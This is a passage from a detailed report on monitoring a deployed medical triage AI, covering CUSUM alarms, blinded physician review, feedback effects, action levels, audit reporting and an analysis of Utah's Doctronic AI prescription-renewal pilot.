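The clinic first chooses the change it wants to detect, here a rise from 2% to 4%. Every reviewed case then adds to the score or subtracts from it, depending on which of the two rates makes the result more likely:

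$$W = \begin{cases} \ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693 & \text{if the AI under-triaged the patient} \\ \ln(0.96/0.98) = -0.021 & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

An error is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so it adds a lot. A correct case is only slightly more likely at 2%, so it subtracts a little. At the end of each month, the clinic adds the month's total to the previous score and resets the score to zero if it is negative:

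$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_{\text{month}})$$

Without the reset, the score would fall so far below zero in a good year that the AI could get much worse before the score rose above zero again.

In the invented service, with an alarm threshold of 4 and unrounded weights, the scores are:

| Month | Errors in 300 cases | Month's total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | −1.90 | 0 |
| February | 8 | −0.48 | 0 |
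| March (new version) | 11 | +1.67 | 1.67 |
| April | 10 | +0.95 | 2.62 |
| May | 12 | +2.38 | 5.00 |

The CUSUM gives an alarm in May, but the control chart gives none because no month reached 14 errors. The CUSUM score rose above zero in March, which suggests that the trouble began then. A second score, built to detect a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, could show whether a later version is better.

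### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold catches a real change sooner but gives more false alarms. Statisticians measure both effects with the average run length, which is the average time until an alarm. The clinic wants this time to be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. To set the threshold, the clinic decides how often it can tolerate a false alarm, simulates thousands of months at the 2% baseline, and raises the threshold until false alarms are that rare.

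| Rule | Average time to a false alarm at 2% | Average time to an alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 errors or more in a month | 2 years | 1.5 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 2 | 4 years | 1.7 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 8 years | 2.0 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 23 years | 2.4 months |
| Control chart, 14 errors or more | 25 years | 3.2 months |

With a threshold of 4, the CUSUM gives false alarms about as rarely as the control chart and detects the doubling about three weeks sooner. The advantage is larger for smaller changes. If the rate rises only to 3%, the CUSUM takes about seven and a half months on average to detect the change, and the control chart takes 14 months.

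For a single chart, a threshold of 3 seems a sensible starting point, since one false alarm in eight years is tolerable. But a clinic that ran ten charts for different groups of patients would get a false alarm about every ten months, and would need a higher threshold.

These figures assume that the clinic knows its baseline error rate. A clinic that finds 36 errors in 1,800 reviews over six months would estimate a rate of 2.0%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 2.8%. If it is 2.5%, the control chart will give a false alarm about every four years instead of every 25. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a short initial period also produced more false alarms than planned.

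Reviewers' mistakes also slow detection. With the single physician described earlier, a true doubling from 2% to 4% appears as a rise from 3.6% to only 5.1%. A control chart built on the higher baseline would detect the doubling in only about one month in ten.

### Testing every month at the 5% level

The first rule in the table is an ordinary significance test run each month. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in up to one month in 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is then up to 46% over 12 months (1 − 0.95¹²) and up to 71% over two years. After a few false alarms, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

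Monthly tests can also miss a lasting change, because each one uses only that month's cases. Ten errors a month for six months would never trigger the rule of 11, even though the six-month error rate would be 3.3% (60 of 1,800 cases). The CUSUM would cross a threshold of 4 in the fifth month.

If the clinic pools all the data since launch and tests again each month, every test adds another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests account for this repeated testing. One kind uses the same weights as the CUSUM but never resets the score. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the results are if the true rate is 4% than if it is 2%. If the true rate is 2%, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the clinic checks. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

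The ratio depends heavily on when the test starts. If the clinic starts one on 1 March, when the vendor installs the new version, the ratio at the end of May is 148. If it starts in January, the two good months before the update reduce the ratio to 14, and there is no alarm yet. The clinic should therefore start a new test at every known update, although each one carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm. It should also keep a CUSUM running to detect unannounced changes.

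Feng and colleagues used alpha spending, another sequential method. The clinic sets a total risk of a false alarm, such as 10% over two years, and spreads it across the period. The alarm limit moves as data come in, which helps when the patients or the model keep changing. For a clinic with many charts, Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that cap the share of alarms that are false.

### The AI, the reviewers or the patients

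After the alarm in May, the clinic knows that physicians and the AI disagree more often than they used to, but a change in the AI may not be the cause.

#### Reading old cases again

To check the reviewers for drift, the clinic can send January's 300 cases through review again, mixed with new cases and with the earlier answers hidden. The patients and the AI's levels are unchanged, so any difference in the results must come from the physicians or their definitions.

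Comparing every urgency level the physicians assigned in the two readings is a far more sensitive test than comparing error counts. Suppose they flag nine cases they had passed in January and pass three they had flagged. The error count doubles from six to 12, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. If they now rate 45 of the 300 cases as more urgent and 20 as less urgent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, and the clinic would conclude that its reviewers have become stricter.

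A full second reading takes about 70 physician hours, so the clinic might do one only after an alarm and, in ordinary months, mix in 30 old cases instead. The old cases should come from several months back, because physicians may remember recent ones.

The English eye screening programme tests its human graders in a similar way. Under its guidance on the test and training system, also titled *Diabetic eye screening*, full participation means grading 200 test image sets a year, and managers receive each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The reference grades come from the system rather than from colleagues, so the test can reveal when a whole team has drifted together. Measuring agreement between two reviewers would miss this drift, because agreement stays high if both become stricter.

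#### Running saved cases again

To check the AI, the clinic keeps a fixed set of perhaps 1,000 cases with settled reference triage levels and runs every new version on them. This needs almost no physician time. If the old version under-triaged 20 of the cases and the new one under-triages 40, the increase can't be due to a change in patients or reviewers.

The clinic should also run the set every week on what it believes is the same version. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the clinic needs several runs to learn how much variation is normal. A larger shift suggests the vendor has changed something without announcing it.

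A triage chatbot is harder to test this way because each saved chat contains the old version's questions. A new version might have asked the woman with the aching back whether she was short of breath, but her saved chat has no answer. The clinic can test how the new version judges the old conversation, but not how well it would have questioned her. A fixed set of cases also goes out of date as diseases and guidelines change, and a vendor that sees the cases can tune the AI to them.

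#### Adjusting for case mix

Suppose the AI under-triages 1% of patients under 65 and 5% of patients 65 or older. In summer, 25% of patients are in the older group, so the overall rate is 2.0%. In winter, 40% are, so the overall rate rises to 2.6%, although the AI is no worse for either group.

The clinic can adjust for this by calculating the winter rate using the summer age mix, which gives 2.0% again. It should report both numbers. The adjusted rate shows that the software hasn't changed, but 2.6% of winter patients still received a level that was too low.

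A CUSUM can make the same adjustment case by case. Each patient gets an expected error rate $p$, and the score tests whether the odds of an error have doubled:

$$W = \ln\frac{2}{1+p} \text{ for an error}, \qquad W = \ln\frac{1}{1+p} \text{ for a correct case}$$

A correct decision for an older patient then subtracts 0.049, about five times as much as one for a younger patient, because an error was more likely for the older patient. The same formula works for the clinic's stratified sample if $p$ is the baseline rate at each of the AI's levels.

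Comparing clinics raises the same difficulty. *Diabetic eye screening*, the English programme's guidance on differences in grading outcomes, reports that the share of people graded as having no retinopathy ranged from 58% to 82% across local services. Most services fell outside the expected range when statisticians assumed that they all had similar patients. The programme now uses a random-effects model, which widens the range to allow for ordinary differences between populations. A wider range reduces false alarms but can hide poor grading that many services share.

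The programme calculates its combined score only once a year, on the grounds that more frequent analysis would make real change hard to measure. Annual analysis would be too slow for a triage AI, which a vendor can replace overnight.

If old cases get the same levels as before, the saved set gives the same results, and the rate has risen within every patient group, the clinic should look for something that neither set of old cases contains, such as a new disease or a broken data feed.

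### When the AI changes the outcome

Patient outcomes can mislead hospitals that are monitoring an AI, because a useful AI changes those outcomes. Many hospitals would still rather use them than physician review. Feng and colleagues give the example of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which warns clinicians that a patient may develop septic shock. If clinicians give antibiotics in time and the patient never goes into shock, the record makes the warning look like a false alarm.

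In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations of a model whose true performance never changed. When its alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of the true value, and its measured positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) by about 65%. A hospital relying on these measurements might mistake the effect of useful alerts for a decline in the model's performance and replace it.

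Triage has the same problem. If the AI sends a man with chest pain to an emergency department and doctors treat him before his heart is damaged, his good recovery can make the referral look like over-triage.

The blinded audit avoids most of this feedback because its reviewers never see a patient's later treatment. Some feedback could still affect the results, though nobody seems to have measured how much in an acuity audit. Patients may learn which words get them seen quickly, or stop using a tool they distrust. Physicians who work with the AI every day may also come to rate urgency as it does, which is a reason to recruit some reviewers from places that don't use it.

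#### Correcting outcome data

For checks that use outcomes, the cleanest solution is to withhold the AI's output from randomly chosen patients. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and practical objections can rule this out, and the ethical objection gets stronger once the AI is part of standard care.

Feng and colleagues (2022) instead monitor only patients who did not get the extra treatment. This is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. It can also work when clinicians use unrecorded information, if the resulting bias stays constant over time. The method works less well when clinicians trust the AI too much. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%, and the model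 got worse mainly for those patients. Few of them remained in the monitored data, so the alarm came much later.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six CUSUM methods with a naive one that ignored such feedback. They simulated a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, where clinicians could respond to a prediction by booking an early follow-up visit. The naive method detected the decline fastest when the model got worse for all patients, partly because the model's measured performance had already dropped when the hospital began using it. In other scenarios the naive method was among the slowest. The best methods that corrected for feedback checked whether the model's risk predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. Randomizing the follow-up visits sped up detection in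 some scenarios and slowed it in others.

Ansari and colleagues object that both approaches test whether performance has changed but not by how much. Their method estimates how many bad outcomes the AI's alerts prevented and adds them to the count of correct alerts. Suppose the AI raises alerts for 100 patients, 30 of them deteriorate, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents deterioration in another 20. The measured predictive value is 30%, and the corrected value is 50%.

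The correction requires an estimate of how well the treatment works, and no data can fully confirm the assumptions behind that estimate. It also applies only to yes-or-no predictions, so it can't yet handle a triage system with four levels. All of these comparisons between methods come from simulations. Blinded review of acuity is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't require a model of what would have happened to patients without the AI.

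### Watching the inputs

Physicians review a chart days or weeks after the encounter, while software that monitors the inputs can check all 10,000 encounters every night. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and data delays were early signs of trouble, while outcome-based monitoring was delayed until staff documented the outcomes. If the medication list is suddenly empty in 15% of encounters instead of 2%, the clinic should investigate without waiting for May's CUSUM.

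With so many encounters, though, even trivial changes can be statistically significant. A standard test will detect a rise in the share of patients over 65 from 25% one month to 27% the next, but in the case-mix example that rise moves the under-triage rate only from 2.00% to 2.08%.

Dolin and colleagues test separately for a shift in the data and a drop in performance. The performance test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin the clinic chose in advance. In their scheme, this test runs only after a shift is detected, so fewer labels are needed. For an AI that a vendor can update, running the audit continuously is safer, because an update can lower performance without shifting the inputs.

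Monitoring the AI's outputs can catch some changes that monitoring its inputs misses. If the share of patients told to stay home jumps from 30% to 36% on the day of an update, something has changed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study run entirely on a computer, used CUSUMs to test, without needing the correct answers, whether an imaging AI's odds of reporting a finding had doubled or halved, after adjusting for factors such as age and sex. But the output rate would stay the same if an AI started telling the wrong 30% of patients to stay home.

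Two newer methods try to track accuracy more closely without a physician reading every case. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a system that compares a brain-bleed detector with five independent models and flags scans on which they disagree. More disagreement may be an early sign of drift, although all six can make the same error. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes work by Coombs and colleagues, who use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compare them with an imaging AI's answers. Staff then inspect the mismatches. The language model also makes mistakes, which the review lists as a further source of uncertainty. The method requires an expert's written report for each patient, and no such report exists when an AI tells someone to rest at home.

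## Acting on the results and reporting them

Suppose the AI told a woman to rest at home. The physician who reviews her file doesn't know this. He marks "emergency care" and opens the next file. If nobody compares his recommendation with the AI's until the end of the month, nobody will phone her until then.

### Calling the patient back

Somebody who is not a reviewer has to break the blinding. In the invented clinic, the software alerts a coordinator as soon as either physician marks a case as an emergency. The coordinator can see the AI's level and, if it was lower, passes the case to the on-call clinician, who opens the full record and phones the patient within the hour, without waiting for the other reading or for adjudication. Nobody tells the reviewers about the call, so they stay blinded and what the clinician learns doesn't affect the reference acuity. The coordinator also screens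 out seeded cases and old cases on their second reading, so that the clinic doesn't phone patients about old chats.

If the two physicians mark ten different patients as emergencies between them, as in the earlier kappa example, the clinician makes ten calls a month. Some calls will worry a patient needlessly, but all ten take only a couple of hours. For less serious under-triage, such as "within weeks" for a patient who needed a doctor within 48 hours, the clinician can wait for the final level and call the next working day.

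The clinician asks how the patient is, tells her what to do now, and then explains that the tool's advice was less urgent than a physician's would have been. A patient who has recovered should hear this too, because she may rely on the tool again. These rules are a proposal, because no published audit of live triage seems to describe a procedure for recalling patients.

The woman was in an emergency department by evening, so even a call the next morning would have come too late. After a month, nearly every emergency in the sample is over because the patient has been treated, has recovered or has died. A monthly review can therefore measure how safe the service was, but it can protect only later patients. Reading the sample faster would help only a little, because it contains about 3% of encounters. If the AI misses 19 emergencies a month, an equal-chance sample includes one about every 50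 days.

The clinic can still shorten the delay. It waits three days after each week ends to identify emergency visits, so the encounters are three to ten days old when it draws them. It could instead draw ten cases every night and read them the next morning. Three days later, it would move the cases of any patients who had made an emergency visit into the emergency-visit group and weight only the remaining cases.

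### Action levels

If the error rate rises, the vendor will probably ask for another month of data. The clinic can refuse more easily if it has already written down what it will do and when.

The service will find few established rules to copy for acting on audit results. A review of reviews by El Arab and colleagues describes thresholds for action and corrective responses as weakly standardised. It cites a 2024 review by Andersen and colleagues in which only nine of 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI described methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. General advice is easier to find. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, advises departments to specify in advance which events require reassessment or suspension. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists responses that become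 stronger as the risk increases, from reviewing a system to recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing it. The levels below are an untested starting point for the invented service.

| Action | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Investigate | CUSUM score of 2, or any missed emergency in the random sample |
| Restrict | Two missed emergencies with the same main complaint in the random sample within three months |
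| Return to human triage | CUSUM score of 4 |
| Stop | A fault that could affect any patient, such as answers that reach the AI incomplete |

An investigation takes few resources, so the clinic can set a low threshold for starting one and accept an occasional false alarm. With the spring scores, the clinic would start investigating at the end of April (2.62) and return to human triage at the end of May (5.00).

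If the clinic restricts the AI, nurses triage one kind of patient, such as everyone with chest or back pain, and the AI triages the rest. If the clinic returns to human triage, nurses assign every patient's triage level, but the AI can still ask its questions and record a level that no patient sees. If the clinic stops using the AI, it takes the tool offline and gives patients a phone number.

All of this requires six to seven full-time nurses, because 10,000 encounters a month at six minutes each take 1,000 nurse hours. Nurses also make mistakes. If they under-triaged 5% of the 9,500 patients while the faulty AI under-triaged 4%, switching to nurses would put 95 more patients a month at risk. The clinic should have its physicians review some nurse-triaged cases, blinded in the same way, before it needs the nurses as a fallback. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends arranging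 either a human-only pathway or a rollback, which means reinstalling an earlier version. If the trouble began with an update and the vendor has kept the old version, a rollback is usually the better choice.

### Who may pause the system

One named person on duty should be able to pause the AI at any hour, without asking the vendor or the board. The clinic can give this power to the medical director and a deputy. Restarting should take more people, including someone who doesn't run the triage service, because patients can die if the AI is restarted too early, while a needless pause takes up nurses' time.

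Abdelqader and colleagues advise against unsupervised patient triage without formal evidence and governance, and recommend deciding who is accountable before deployment. Otherwise, they note, vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service while institutions point to the vendors' certifications. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes dividing the monitoring duties in the purchase contract. The contract can also give the clinic the right to pause use without penalty, notice of every update, and access to the previous version.

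A clinic that left drift monitoring to the vendor would be relying on a company that doesn't know the correct acuity levels either. This is a weakness in the division of labour proposed in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), where developers track drift and system stability while the organizations that adopt their products check workflow and user safety.

### Finding the cause

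The best published account of this work comes from radiology. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 in-house imaging algorithms, which it runs more than 10,000 times a week. Staff who notice an error file a ticket. Software sorts the tickets by severity, the IT team looks for the cause, and the person who reported the error hears when the team has resolved it. A committee requires a yearly review of each algorithm.

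Several of the problems came from system changes or user error rather than the model's judgment. One algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero because someone had renamed a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. Staff ran the algorithm on request until they fixed the rules. Another stopped after the technical architecture changed, and the team retired it because a similar model was available. An odd spike in activity came from a new user clicking on the wrong results. These algorithms were in live use, but they don't assign acuity, and the Mayo team found the problems by counting runs and clicks rather than by blinded review.

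The triage clinic has to start from wrong answers. Physicians found 33 under-triaged patients from March to May. Suppose 12 of them had pain in the chest, back, jaw or arm, compared with one of the 14 found in January and February. Staff run the 12 saved conversations through the old version, which assigns the right triage level in ten of them. The vendor then discovers that someone shortened the prompt on 1 March and deleted a line about pain that spreads.

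A pattern found by searching 33 cases may be due to chance, so before restricting the AI, the clinic can review 100 other recent encounters with the same kinds of pain. If the pattern holds, the clinic should search the AI's log for every such patient since 1 March and call back those who still need care.

### Checking the repair

The vendor restores the deleted line, and the repaired AI gets all 12 cases right. This is weak evidence that the repair works, because the vendor knew the answers. The clinic should share only some of its error cases with the vendor and keep the others for testing. Even those are old cases, though, and the AI may do worse on current patients. El Arab and colleagues cite a review of 75 silent evaluations, in which hospitals ran an AI on current patients without acting on its output. Performance often declined when models moved from old records to current patients.

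A sample of fresh cases can also mislead if it is too small. If the repair did nothing and the true under-triage rate were still 4%, the next 300 reviews would find eight or fewer errors about 15% of the time, which would look like an improvement on May's 12. The clinic can instead draw 600 new encounters while nurses are still assigning the levels, and restart the AI only if physicians find 16 or fewer errors. A version still at 4% would pass about 5% of the time, and one back at 2% about 90% of the time. The extra 300 reviews take about 70 physician hours.

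### What the report must contain

The report should include enough information for an outsider to check the audit. The example report below uses the stratified sample described earlier and includes the woman's case.

| Item | Report for 1–30 September |
|---|---|
| System | Version 5.2 all month, with the same prompt and thresholds |
| Frame | 9,500 encounters below emergency care, from the AI's log; 640 unfinished chats outside the frame |
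| Selection | Random draw by a university statistician: 150 from "48 hours", 75 from "within weeks", 75 from self-care |
| Missing cases | None of the 300 |
| What reviewers saw | Patients' answers and the records the AI had; not the AI's level, its comments or later events |
| Agreement between reviewers | Same level in 240 of 300 cases; weighted kappa 0.80; kappa for emergencies alone 0.32 |
| Under-triage, weighted | 2.0% (95% interval 0.9% to 4.4%), about 193 patients |
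| Stricter scoring | 6.0% if the AI must choose the more urgent of two defensible levels |
| By AI level | 48 hours 4.0% (1.8% to 8.5%); within weeks 1.3% (0.2% to 7.2%); self-care 1.3% (0.2% to 7.2%) |
| Spanish speakers | 0 errors in 15 cases, too few to judge |
| Over-triage among emergency referrals | 10 of 50, or 20% (11% to 33%) |
| Missed emergencies, weighted | 3 in the sample, about 73 patients, or 0.8% (0.2% to 2.6%) |
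| Targeted review | 12 missed emergencies among 60 patients with emergency visits, kept out of the rates above |
| Actions | Ten patients called; investigation of all three missed emergencies under way; no restriction |
| Reviewers' interests | No ties to the vendor; the clinic pays by the hour |

The report then describes the missed emergencies in the random sample one by one.

| Patient | AI's level | Follow-up |
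|---|---|---|
| Woman, 50s: sick, sweaty, ache between shoulder blades | Self-care | Reached after 6 days; another hospital had treated her for a heart attack |
| Man, 30s: asthma getting worse despite his inhaler | 48 hours | Reached after 5 days; recovered after urgent care |
| Woman, 70s: hit her head, takes a blood thinner | 48 hours | No answer to three calls; letter sent |

Reporting individual cases lets readers dispute the physicians' judgment and notice patterns they couldn't see from a rate of 0.8%. The version number and dates are equally important, because a rate averaged over two versions may not be accurate for either.

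### How 98% agreement can hide missed emergencies

A vendor could replace the whole report with one sentence: "Our AI agrees with physicians 98% of the time." In this invented month, that sentence is true:

| | Needed emergency care | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI chose emergency care | 400 | 100 |
| AI chose a lower level | 100 | 9,400 |

If the AI gave all of the 9,400 the right level, it agreed with physicians on 9,800 of 10,000 patients. It also missed 100 of the 500 emergencies, or one in five. A tool that never sent anyone to emergency care could reach 95% agreement, because only 5% of these patients needed it.

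The sentence can also omit other choices. The vendor might have counted answers one level off as agreement, dropped the cases on which physicians disagreed, or shown physicians the AI's answer first.

### What reporting guidelines cover

Among reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a study should disclose, DECIDE-AI comes closest to covering live use. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts and presented it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It covers early, small-scale evaluations in which the AI affects real patients. Its 27 items include the system's version, the timing and effects of any modifications, missing input data, results for subgroups, conflicts of interest, and significant errors with their causes and possible harm. It has no item on sampling weights, blinding reviewers or agreement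 between reviewers. Its item on agreement concerns clinicians who use the AI and can see its advice.

Diagnostic accuracy guidelines fill some of these gaps. Under the STARD checklist, published by the EQUATOR Network, researchers should report how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing and unclear results, and whether the people who set the reference could see the test result. They should also include a cross-tabulation like the one above, which would expose the 98% claim. STARD-AI keeps the core of STARD and adds items on the origin of the data, annotation, external evaluation and fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. But STARD is for a single study. A monthly audit report also has to cover changes since the last report, the action levels, the patients called back and what the clinic did.

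No guideline for routine monitoring seems to exist yet. A systematic review summarised in *AI in Healthcare* found that 20 of 26 guidelines for medical AI target preclinical or translational research. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* reports a similar gap in drug safety, where existing AI guidelines don't fully cover audit trails for individual cases or escalation to regulators. A workshop report, *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), calls on journals and regulators to define what hospitals and developers must report after deployment. Until they do, a clinic can combine DECIDE-AI with STARD and add the missing items itself. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly proposes adding seven fields for AI evaluations to existing guidelines rather than publishing a separate one.

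### Who receives the report

The medical director needs to know about missed emergencies the same day, and the clinic's board needs the full report every month. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) drafted a reporting checklist that includes summaries for executives, but a board that reads only a summary may see only the 98% figure. Triage nurses should also get the report so they can watch for the same errors, and so should the vendor, because other clinics use the same software.

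A single clinic might need years to see a rare failure that 50 clinics could find together in a month. A regulator can combine reports from many places, as Utah may do with the monthly reports it receives on one AI programme. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends both local and national protocols for adverse events, to spot patterns in an AI's errors.

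### Publication and peer-review secrecy

US hospitals traditionally keep such reviews confidential. State peer-review laws generally prevent plaintiffs from obtaining a committee's discussions of a physician's care, although the details vary widely. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects material that a provider assembles for a registered patient safety organization. Neither protection covers the original medical record, so the clinic can still tell the woman what happened to her.

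The argument for keeping audit results secret is that people speak more freely when their words can't be used in a lawsuit. A physician may hesitate to write "missed emergency" if the phrase could decide a case against her employer, and a clinic may prefer not to audit at all. Publication can also penalize clinics that audit thoroughly. A clinic with strict reviewers and good links to other hospitals will report more errors than one that barely checks, and newspapers will compare the two numbers. And a published description such as "woman, 50s, heart attack" may identify a patient in a small town.

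The first reason to publish audit results is that patients can't otherwise judge the advice they get. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes public records for consequential clinical AI that include updates, de-identified incidents and corrective actions, while protecting privacy, security and legitimate commercial secrets. When a clinic keeps its results secret, other clinics that buy the same software can't learn from what it found. Secrecy also helps explain why researchers can find so few live audits.

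Whether an AI's audit results should be confidential depends largely on whether the AI is more like a clinician or a piece of equipment. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* compares monitoring AI both to the professional evaluation of clinicians and to routine quality control of imaging equipment. Evaluations of clinicians are usually confidential because a career is at stake, but few people would defend keeping a scanner's failure rate secret. The AI is much more like the scanner, so the case for keeping its results confidential is weak. That case may be stronger for the audit's records of how well individual physicians read the files.

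The clinic can publish the specimen's main table, including the actions, and shorten the case descriptions until they identify nobody. It can keep the reviewers' notes, names and individual error rates in the protected file. A lawyer should set up this division before the first sample is drawn, because the clinic may lose protection for the rest of a protected file if it publishes part of it, and some state laws may not cover audits of software at all.

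## What existing audit programmes do and have found

In Utah, an AI system decides whether a patient can renew a prescription or has to see a physician first, and physicians check its decisions. The system doesn't assign acuity, but its choice between approving a renewal and escalating the case is a little like choosing between telling a patient to stay at home and sending her to be seen. Programmes that recheck samples of eye photographs, cervical smears, scans and emergency calls have existed for much longer, though most of them check work done by people rather than software.

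### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced its pilot of an AI system, built by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions, and promised to publish the findings (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. The AI checks the bottle against Surescripts, a network that shares pharmacy records, then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can renew about 190 drugs, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

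The dangerous error is to renew a drug for someone who needed a physician. If the AI renews a blood thinner for a man who has noticed black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, he may go on bleeding. Escalating a healthy woman who has taken the same allergy tablet for ten years only wastes a physician's time.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bases the amount of checking on how many patients the AI has handled. Officials and the company signed the terms in October 2025, although the title still says "Draft".

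| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The agreement specifies 250 patients, in two places. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA Health Forum, also gives 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, instead gives the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, as does *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore.

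The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so the rule as the press reported it would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, including 250 for blood thinners and related drugs. Under the actual rule, the first 250 patients might include only a handful who take a blood thinner, so the AI could move to the next phase with almost no evidence on those patients.

Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but in April the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) still described clinician review soon after each prescription.

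Reviewing cases afterwards makes more sense for prescription renewals than for triage acuity ratings. A physician who finds a bad renewal a week later can usually phone the patient and stop the drug before they have taken most of a 90-day supply, but finding a missed heart attack a week later prevents much less of the harm.

Only phase three would be a sampling audit like the triage clinic's. The agreement calls it a "structured sampling approach" without specifying who draws the sample or how, although the April letter describes random sampling. The percentage also allows different sample sizes. If Doctronic processed 1,000 renewals a month, physicians could review 50 or 100 of them. If they found no errors in a month, that would rule out an error rate above about 6% with 50 reviews, or about 3% with 100.

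### 91% or 97% agreement

In May, Utah published a data sheet on the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's summary, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%.

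According to Fierce Healthcare, the 97% figure is the share of renewals that at least one physician considered appropriate. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the request. The first asked for more information on nine of every 100 renewals, and the second agreed with the AI on about six of those.

Both numbers are correct, but 91% is the fairer measure of agreement because a second reading of only the disputed cases can only raise the AI's score. The second review in the Sentinel study had the same problem. If second physicians had also read the 91 undisputed renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86 of the 100.

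Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Applied to 1,000 cases, the first physicians' judgments look like this:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

Physicians wanted more than a routine renewal in 258 cases, and the AI had recommended renewal in 65 of them, or 25%. If only the renewals that both physicians questioned count as errors, the share drops to about 10%. Either figure is a better measure of safety than 91% or 97%, because most renewals are easy. The 25% may still overstate how many of these patients were in danger, since a physician may ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal.

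The percentages are also imprecise. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, and neither article gives the number of cases. If physicians had reviewed 180 renewals, which is 72% of 250, the 95% interval around the 91% figure would be 86% to 94%.

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits and reported that their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. The task differed from the pilot's, and the company tested its own product, but the result is still a reason not to use offline agreement to predict how often physicians will agree with an AI in live use.

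### What the Utah reviewers could see

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they weren't blinded. In phase one, they approve or question renewals that the AI has already recommended. They also couldn't have called an escalation overly cautious without knowing that the AI had escalated the case. Anchoring on the AI's decisions could have raised the agreement rate, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

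In the undated slides *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the medical licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This would be impressive if pairs of physicians had independently read the same random cases, but the slides don't describe such a comparison. The second readings in the data sheet can't replace it, because physicians did them only where the first reader had disagreed with the AI.

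Reviewers can also miss errors because they lack information. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a pharmacy record may leave out recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug. Suppose a woman's kidneys have deteriorated since her last prescription and she doesn't know it. If the AI approves the renewal, a physician who reads only what the AI gathered may approve it too. The audit would count this as agreement, even though the patient receives a drug that could harm her.

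The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that it record why any patients decline. The state chose not to make either compulsory, partly because many patients have no regular doctor. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions with limited records. But it conceded that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers.

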